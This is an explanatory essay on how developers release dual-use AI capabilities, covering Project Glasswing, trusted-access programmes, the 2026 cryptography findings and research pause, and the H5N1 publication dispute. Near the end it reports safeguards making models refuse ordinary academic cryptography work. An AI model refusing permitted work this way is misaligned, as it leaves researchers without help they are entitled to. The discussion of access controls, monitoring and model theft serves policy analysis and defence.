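# Staged release, restricted coalitions or non-release for dual-use AI capabilities that will spread

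## The capability, the three responses and the events of 2026

The developer of an AI model with a dual-use capability, meaning one that helps both protection and attack, can respond with non-release, a restricted coalition or staged release. The leading example in 2026 is skill at finding exploitable flaws in software. Some errors in large programs let an outsider crash a machine, steal its data or take control of it, and for a long time only a few experts could find the worst of them. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), limited access to the model to a group of companies and foundations that Anthropic had picked.

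One flaw from that announcement shows how much the work of defenders and attackers overlaps. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, contained an error for 27 years that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. Defenders and attackers, whether people or models, look for such errors in the same way. They read the code, guess at an input the programmers did not foresee, and try it. A defender then tells the program's maintainers, who write a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, while an attacker sends the input to other people's machines. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD error and the maintainers patched it, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it.

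Because the two sides ask a model for the same help, a developer cannot reliably tell them apart by reading their requests. Anthropic made this point in June, when it launched two successors to Mythos Preview, and extended it to biology. One of the new models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That is useful for gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses as carriers, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus. A developer can instead look at who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that in April OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, began to rely less on limiting what its models would do and more on checking who was using them.

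### Why a restriction is temporary

All three responses assume that other developers will reach the capability too. Anthropic wrote in April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. In December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Some evidence had already suggested in the spring that the lead was small. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller and cheaper public models.

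Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, described several routes by which the capability could spread. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, keep improving, and on past trends they were about eight months behind the best closed models. A rival state could build its own model or copy an existing one by distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's answers. Ee and Kraprayoon compared restriction to a quarantine, which gives a society time to prepare but does not cure anyone. They borrowed the term "adaptation buffer" for the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and its general availability.

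The head start is a narrower quantity that matters more for the choice between the responses. It is the time between defenders' first use of a capability and attackers' first use of an equivalent one. A developer can lengthen it by sharing early with defenders and by keeping attackers away from its own model, but it can't delay attackers beyond the day somebody else supplies an equivalent. Suppose that day comes eight months after the developer first shares the capability. A software company invited at the outset has eight months to find and fix its flaws. A hospital network that spends three months applying for access has five. A water utility that has to wait for the public release may have none, though it benefits if the invited companies' patches happen to cover the software it runs.

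Under strict non-release, outside defenders cannot start using the capability to prepare, but a developer or a government can still warn them in general terms. In December, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to move to newer standards for the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the methods they had used to find weaknesses in the old ones.

### A scale from closed to open

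*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorted the systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release. Nobody outside the developer, or even outside one team, can use any part of a fully closed system. The next three levels are gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or chat window, and access through a programming interface, which lets outsiders build the model into their own software. The last two are downloadable models and fully open ones, which include training data and code. Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, saw the same trade-off at every level between openness, which allows outside audits and research and keeps power from collecting in a few rich companies, and closedness, which makes misuse easier to control.

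Her example of a staged release was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first on hosted servers, but the parameters leaked 12 days later. A developer can keep to such a schedule only as long as it can prevent the model from leaking.

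In *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane describes how a developer can share a capability without handing over the model behind it. Users send requests to computers that the developer controls and receive answers, but never hold the model's parameters. The developer has to limit what people can do with the model and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Toh and Jain write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that a developer with such an arrangement can monitor use, slow it down, investigate abuse, revoke an account, improve the safeguards, or shut the model off. None of these measures works on a copy of the parameters that somebody has downloaded.

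Three questions drawn from these two works help classify the responses of 2026: who may use the model, who chooses those users, and whether the developer can revoke access.

| Response | Who may use the model | Who chooses the users | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The developer, and perhaps a government | The developer | Outsiders have none to lose |
| Restricted coalition | Organisations on an invited list | The developer, sometimes in consultation with a government | Yes, if the model stays on hosted servers |
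| Trusted-access programme | Anyone who passes stated checks of identity and purpose | Applicants come forward and the developer checks them | Yes, user by user |
| Staged release | Wider groups in turn, and at the end the general public | The developer at first; at the last step, users themselves | Yes, until the developer publishes the parameters |
| Open weights, for comparison | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody | No |

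Non-release covers the findings as well as the model, because a list of unpatched flaws is dangerous whether a person or a model compiled it. This also limits the effect of withdrawal, listed further down the table. A developer can close a coalition member's account, but the member's staff will remember the flaws they have seen.

Companies join a coalition by invitation, whereas they can apply to a trusted-access programme. A company outside a coalition has no way to apply and no published standard to meet. Trusted-access programmes do publish a standard, so an applicant who is refused is at least refused on stated grounds. Such a programme is usually a middle step in a staged release, which is why there are four terms for three responses.

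People who have permission to use a model may still be unable to use it in practice. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes a system's availability from its accessibility, which depends on cost, ease of use and fit with the user's needs, such as coverage of less common languages. Anthropic gave its chosen partners up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens, which would matter more to a volunteer project than to a bank.

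### Where the responses run together

In practice the responses were less separate than they look in the table. Project Glasswing began as a restricted coalition and became the first stage of a staged release. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations also took part. Anthropic said that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the same announcement it said that it eventually wanted models of that class to be used safely "at scale", once its safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring that block or detect harmful use) could stop the most dangerous outputs. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a public version less than three months later. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the specialised tier of a three-tier programme to which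 security professionals could apply.

OpenAI's approach looked more open than Anthropic's from the start, but the two overlapped. In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to a trusted-access programme, while about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by Axios' count. But OpenAI's most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, would go first to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and to the rest later.

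A developer can also release a model without releasing its full dual-use capability. June's public model, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying system. At launch, when Fable 5's filters classed a public user's request as cybersecurity, an older, weaker model answered instead. The public therefore had nearly all of the new model's abilities, but only the coalition had its full hacking skill. One could call this a staged release because a version of the model was public, but for attack and defence the capability matters more, and by that measure the restricted coalition was still in place.

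The people in this argument differ over how narrow the first group should be, how long it should have the capability to itself, and what should end the arrangement. Few of them defend a permanent coalition or an immediate release with no checks. Solaiman described staged release as running over a period fixed in advance. In April, Anthropic made the next step conditional on adequate safeguards and gave no date. In the summer, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and promised general availability within weeks. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to a date, but a date takes no account of whether the patches are ready. A condition can, but someone has to judge when it has been met, and in April that judgment was Anthropic's to make.

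### Security, speed and equal access

Three measures cover most of what people want from these arrangements. The first is security, measured by how much harm attackers do across all the systems people depend on, not just those of the chosen defenders. The number of flaws a model finds is a poor substitute, because finding a flaw doesn't make the finder any safer if nobody patches it.

The second is speed, meaning how soon people benefit from a new model. Ee and Kraprayoon concede that restriction delays useful and even lifesaving innovations, because a general-purpose model that can find software flaws has many other uses. Delay also affects security, because defenders are among those kept waiting. OpenAI made this complaint about the restricted start of GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the procedure "keeps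 the best tools from users", among whom it counted cyber defenders and global partners.

The third is equal access across countries. The first Glasswing group leaned heavily towards large American firms, as Ee and Kraprayoon noted, although much of the world's important digital infrastructure lies elsewhere. Some of the inequality is deliberate. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Governments can also impose inequality at short notice. In June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an American order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had to switch both models off for all its customers to comply. Patches are easier to share across borders than model access. A flaw that an American firm fixes in a common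 web browser is also fixed for users in Kenya once they update, but software that only Kenyan banks use doesn't benefit unless somebody with access examines it.

The measures often pull against one another. A short list of members is easier to vet and watch than a long one, and it leaves more defenders waiting and more countries out. How much weight each deserves is partly a question of values, but much of the disagreement is over facts, and most of the relevant facts date from a few months of 2026:

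- **7 April:** Anthropic starts Project Glasswing and limits Claude Mythos Preview to invited organisations.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing group.
- **12 June:** The US government issues its export control directive on both models, which the Commerce Department ends on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.
- **26 June to 9 July:** OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group, with the public launch set for 9 July, as reported by Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.
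- **6 October:** Anthropic widens access to its Mythos models through a three-tier programme for security professionals who apply and qualify.
- **5 December:** Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and withhold their methods.

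## The case for non-release

Non-release is the slowest of the three responses, so a developer that chooses it has to show that the gain in security is worth the wait. A developer that withholds a capability this month can still release it next month, but it may be unable to undo a release. While nobody knows how much harm the capability could do, waiting gives the developer time to find out before it decides, at least until somebody else supplies the same capability.

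The argument is stronger where no quick defence exists. OpenBSD's maintainers could patch their old error, but a patch can't fix a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm. Every program, server and payment card that relies on the algorithm has to switch to another one, which can take years, and the switch doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). Some biological harms also lack a quick defence, since a vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and longer to reach most people.

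Even a short delay can help if defenders can use the time to protect themselves. With encryption they often can, because engineers can replace a weak algorithm without knowing how the attack works. Suppose a bank needs twelve months to replace an algorithm, and a hostile state would discover the attack independently after nine. If the discoverer publishes the attack at once, the bank is exposed for twelve months. If the discoverer warns the bank but withholds the attack, the bank is exposed for three. If the discoverer tells nobody, the bank starts work in month nine at the earliest and is exposed for at least twelve months from then. On these assumptions, complete silence delays the exposure but does not shorten it, so the case for non-release is strongest when the discoverer also warns defenders.

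### Model, method and fact

A discoverer can withhold the model, the method or the fact, but people who argue about non-release often treat these as one decision. The model is the AI system, which can find other weaknesses. The method is the procedure for exploiting one weakness, which a competent reader can repeat without the model. The fact is the existence of the weakness, which a discoverer can disclose in more or less detail by saying only that something is wrong, naming the affected algorithm, or stating how much easier an attack has become.

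An attacker who obtains the model may get many future discoveries as well as the present one, whereas obtaining a method gives them a single attack. Even knowing that an attack exists is of some use to attackers, since people search harder for a result once they know it can be found. But most defenders of encrypted systems mainly need to know that an attack exists and which algorithm it affects. Maintainers of ordinary software can't fix a flaw until somebody shows them where it is, and that information is most of what an attacker would need. So a warning without a method suits cryptography much better than it suits the software flaws that Mythos Preview found.

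### The cryptography findings of 2026

Most encrypted connections begin with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a line that anyone may be listening to. They rely on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knew, practically impossible to reverse. RSA, a widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and gets similar protection from shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody has built one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published replacement standards in 2024, known as post-quantum cryptography. Most of them rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In June 2026, Matishak and Martin write, President Trump gave federal agencies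 until 2035 to finish moving to the new standards, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Defenders therefore already had replacement standards when AI models found weaknesses in the older systems.

The companies began private talks with the government in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. In VandeHei's account, they had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI later described the discoveries as weaknesses that their researchers had found separately while testing unreleased models. Both accounts can be true, because cryptographers speak of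 a weakness when an attack needs less computing power than it should, even if it still needs more than anyone has. The fact that the two companies found the weaknesses independently also suggests that others could.

On 30 November Anthropic published a different set of results, on lattices, and many people later confused the two. It had first shown the work to the government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers. The attack needs a quantum computer, and Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls the resources needed to threaten today's systems astronomical. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, explain that longer keys strengthen the new standards less than expected, but only at key sizes too large to be practical. Anthropic published this method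 because nobody could use it against a working system. It was withholding other methods that same week, which suggests that it judged each result separately by the danger to systems in use.

On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly made the undisclosed findings public. They announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA separately urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards at once. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind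 US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The NSA also issued technical guidance, mainly for operators of those sensitive networks and their contractors. It told them to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites, software publishers and cryptocurrencies commonly use. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken these methods. It suggested using larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, until systems can move to the new standards.

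Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part three days later, in a joint statement on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", that the post-quantum standards did not share them, and that the public faced no immediate threat. They had reported the findings promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not name any algorithm. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun to strengthen the safeguards on their commercial and internal models. Both companies brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish earlier.

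People could follow the advice without knowing anything about the attack. Large organisations could start replacing their algorithms. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told ordinary users to keep their software up to date so that they would get the better algorithms. The companies also set themselves new deadlines, which is some evidence that they took the warning seriously, since migrating early costs them money.

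### The pause in research

The American government had asked for findings to be withheld and, in a larger step, for the research itself to stop. The fullest account is a Reuters report of 6 December, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, writing the same day, was less sure that every company had complied.

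The NSA had also shown the companies proposals for stricter rules. Under these, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first, and the companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. As of that report, the companies had accepted the request to pause, and the other proposals were under discussion.

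According to VandeHei, one reason for the pause was that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A pause offers protection that locking up finished results does not, because results that were never produced can't be stolen. But it doesn't protect against theft of the model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* that the companies are still training better models, which make the same discoveries easier, and that a thief who took the parameters could do the research independently. A pause on cryptography research alone therefore protects most when the models are well guarded.

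Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast released on 6 December. He called cryptography a huge national security issue and said the government was right to decide that it should settle "who sees what when". He also argued for close cooperation on technical grounds, because people who design new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and those attacks may well work on older algorithms too. The same point counts against stopping this research, because a company that stops looking for attacks also gives up part of the work of building replacements.

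On 8 December the NSA answered the reports by saying that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), and that it was helping the companies protect their technology and staff from foreign spies. The agency argued that this protection would let American companies develop the technology at full speed. But it did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research, as DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). Its general denial is therefore hard to weigh against the specific claims of Reuters' two sources.

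Anthropic has applied non-release to some capabilities of its public models. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, quotes a new rule that forbids customers to use Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography". New safeguards enforce the rule for every customer, including security professionals Anthropic has vetted, so the company now offers no trusted tier in this field. Anthropic still lets customers use Claude to add encryption to an app and look for bugs in cryptographic code, so the restriction covers attacks on the mathematics rather than all work on cryptography.

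### What the critics object to

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, objects first that outsiders cannot judge the danger. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he notes that NIST's short statement of 3 December leaves open whether RSA or elliptic curves are affected, and even whether the problem involves quantum computers. NIST expressed confidence in its new standards, but apparently in response to the lattice papers, which were already public. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), after a briefing from the NSA, Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid. That makes it hard to dismiss the findings as a publicity exercise, but it doesn't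 help a hospital decide which of its systems to replace first.

Others tried to work out the missing details in public. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and said it had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. None of this confirmed the details, but it shows that the name of an affected algorithm can be hard to keep secret when the government has to tell people what to stop using.

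Soghoian's second objection is that vague warnings cause panic, which leads to bad upgrades. He expects something like the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. The value of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, replied that people were reading too much into the advisories, and that the change was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. But even a calm engineer had trouble reconciling the advice. The NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for some systems, while Prince told people to assume that RSA was affected. An operator who could not yet adopt the new standards could not tell from this advice whether to spend the next three months moving to a larger RSA key.

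This objection concerns how much of the fact to release and leaves the case for withholding the method largely intact. Naming the affected algorithms and giving a rough cost of an attack would have helped people set priorities without giving anyone a procedure, though it would also have told attackers where to look. But once several well-informed people had publicly pointed to elliptic curves, continued silence probably hid less from a capable state than from an ordinary network operator.

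Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who received the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, takes a narrower position than Soghoian. She welcomes coordination between the companies, the security agencies and cryptographers, and regards careful disclosure as essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest disclosed in the article, but her argument does not depend on it.

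Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely carry out the research forbidden to Americans, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and the pause lasts a few more months, a government with no reason to warn anyone could be the first to find the next weakness.

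Mowshowitz, an AI commentator willing to defend a pause if the danger is great enough, thinks governments can restrict this kind of mathematics and have done so for decades. He estimates that a halt at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two. But nobody would learn in advance what will break, and many discoveries might arrive at once when the work resumed. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of advanced encryption programs and ultimately failed. Restrictions may be easier to enforce today, while only a few companies have models good enough for the work, but that advantage shrinks as others catch up.

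Anthropic and OpenAI accepted much of the argument about rivals. In their joint statement, they defended testing models for cryptographic ability because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cited Goldwasser's point that slower research at home would not stop adversaries. They replied to critics of secrecy that everyone could protect themselves by following the NSA's steps. On the evidence of that first week, their case for keeping the methods secret was stronger than their case for the pause. Operators could begin to migrate without seeing an attack, but neither the companies nor the agencies had explained how a prolonged halt would keep defenders ahead of researchers in other countries.

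The limits on commercial models also hinder defenders. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but says that engineers need capable models to understand a new attack, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Some of his colleagues have already had models refuse ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may block the design of new cryptography, along with some number theory and complexity theory, and expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's users, so the safeguards could obstruct much of their work and still affect very few sessions overall.

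### An earlier attempt with influenza papers

An earlier attempt to publish a fact and withhold its method involved the H5N1 bird flu virus, which rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote papers showing that altered forms of the virus could spread through the air between mammals. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication.

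In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. The government was to arrange for scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full versions. The board's recommendation was not binding. Both journals were willing to consider the plan, but *Science* would cooperate only if the government had a clear scheme for sharing the missing details. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this line of work, which ended up lasting about a year.

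The plan failed over how to share the full papers. Somebody had to hold them, decide who qualified to read them and make sure that readers kept them secret. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts and officials in Geneva, including the lead researchers and representatives of the journals. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. American freedom-of-information law might also have forced the government to release papers it held, and export controls complicated sending unpublished technical details abroad. Many of the people with the best claim to those details worked abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating and health laboratories wanted to know which changes in the virus to watch for.

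The method was not much of a secret by then, because Fouchier had discussed his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. In March 2012 the board examined revised versions of both papers and heard further evidence about their risks and benefits. It now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Its members backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

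Board members who had read the details were still divided over full publication, and six of them thought the risk too great in Fouchier's case. Under the plan for partial publication, the conclusions would be published and selected people would receive the method. The plan collapsed mainly because nobody could arrange to share the method this way, and the participants in Geneva did not think that publishing the conclusions alone would serve public health well enough.

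| Case | Did the public get the model, or the virus? | Did the public get the method? | Did the public get the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | No, the companies found them with unreleased models | No | Yes, but without the names of the algorithms |
| H5N1 papers, the board's first plan | No, the viruses stayed in secure laboratories | No, only approved readers would have had it | Yes |
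| H5N1 papers, the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |

Cryptography avoids part of the difficulty that defeated the influenza plan, because far fewer defenders need the method. A bank can replace an algorithm without reading the attack on it. The cryptographers who check the replacement for a related weakness do need to read the attack, and many of them work outside the United States. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it in public. The NSA's proposals could have the opposite effect, since one of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work so strictly that they could no longer read it.

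## The case for a restricted coalition

Non-release works poorly for ordinary software flaws because maintainers have to find a flaw before they can fix it. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, maintainers would have had to search for flaws with slower methods while other developers built similar models. A restricted coalition lets some maintainers use the model to search.

A small coalition could protect many people because a few organisations maintain software that billions use. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on how AI developers can favour defenders over hackers, reports that Apple has 2.35 billion active devices, Microsoft has more than 1.4 billion, and Linux has 63% of the server operating system market. When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone's operating system, every owner who installs the update benefits. A power company that fixes a flaw in its own billing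 program protects only itself and its customers. Fifty well-chosen members may therefore protect more people than the next five thousand would.

A short list also makes leaks less likely. Suppose each member independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting an attacker into its account. With 50 members, the chance of at least one break-in is about 5% a year. With 200 members it is about 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The developer can also watch 50 members more closely than 5,000. Each new member adds some risk and usually less protection than the one before, so at some size the list should stop growing. That size depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Once they have an equivalent model, breaking into a member's account gains them little, and the developer has much less reason to keep other defenders out.

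### Differential access

*Asymmetry by Design* defines "differential access" as any policy that shapes access to AI hacking skills to give defenders an advantage. It describes three approaches and recommends each for a different level of danger.

The "promote access" approach is for lower-risk models. The developer opens the model to everyone, perhaps publishing its parameters, and may offer money or early access to defenders who would otherwise be slow to use it. This suits a model whose abilities open-weight models already match, because restricting it would deny attackers very little.

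The "Manage Access" approach is for medium-risk models and some high-risk ones. The developer checks who its customers are and sorts them into tiers. In the paper's example, the makers of major operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Startups and independent researchers get a version that will write code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but won't plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its normal safeguards.

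Deny by default is for the most dangerous capabilities. The paper's examples include a system that would let a small criminal group hack as well as a state, and one that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that the usual process of reporting and fixing them breaks down. Only a few thoroughly vetted defenders get access, and the developer monitors them continuously. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments have the capability, which amounts to non-release. The paper advises developers to avoid this extreme if they can, because if a leading state used its own model to attack, or a thief stole one, other defenders would have had no chance to prepare.

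A developer can choose between the approaches by measuring the model's skill on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another counts as a 5.

The developer then has to pick the defenders. The paper ranks them by criticality, meaning how much depends on them, and by maturity, meaning how well they guard their own systems and how readily they can use a new tool. Organisations that score high on both, such as Apple, Microsoft and Cloudflare, should be among the first to get access. So should critical organisations with little spare capacity, such as many water and energy companies, though they will need extra help. Skilled security researchers on whom less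 depends come next.

Attackers also want to break into the most critical suppliers. In the SolarWinds case, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to the company's network management software, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations. A coalition of such suppliers would give a powerful hacking model to companies that attackers already target, so the paper makes good security a condition of access.

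### How Project Glasswing worked

At first, Project Glasswing came close to denying access by default. Anthropic chose the first members, roughly 50, because of the software they built or maintained. The launch partners included three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chipmakers (NVIDIA and Broadcom) and three companies that sell network equipment or security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The other three were JPMorganChase, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project.

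Members could use Mythos Preview to examine their own code and the open-source programs they relied on. Anthropic expected them to search source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure the devices on their networks, and attack their own systems to find weak points. They used the model on servers run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic donated $4 million in cash on top of the usage credits, which were worth up to $100 million. Of the cash, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security organisations, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. Most of the support on offer was therefore model time, but the main shortage soon turned out to be human labour. By May, Anthropic was writing that people could not check, report and fix flaws as fast as the model found them.

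Alongside the members' work, Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. When the model flags a possible flaw, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, while others asked for the model's unchecked findings, which Anthropic sent them directly.

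On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members. This brought the total to roughly 200, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which were rare in the first group. Anthropic looked for codebases where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most new members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

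In the same announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have equivalent models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. On those figures, a coalition of 200 could only be a brief first step.

### What the scans found

The coalition's members reported the most flaws. According to Anthropic, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare counted 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. These are the companies' own counts, and Anthropic published no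 outside check of the total. It said that describing the partners' findings in full would put users at risk.

The evidence from Anthropic's open-source scans is better because outside firms checked some of the findings. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the findings. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

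| Open-source scans | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws, by the models' own count | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings checked, nearly all by outside firms | 1,752, all of which the model had rated severe | 6,376, of any severity |
| Of those checked, confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |

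The high confirmation rates apply only to the findings that somebody checked. The firms give priority to findings that look serious, so the 31,590 they had not reviewed by November may contain a larger share of false alarms. A "confirmed" flaw may also duplicate an earlier report, or be one that the maintainers don't intend to fix because attackers could hardly reach it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check.

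Severity is even less certain. As of May, the model had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and agreed with the rating for 1,094 (62.4%). Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code. The estimate assumes the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones.

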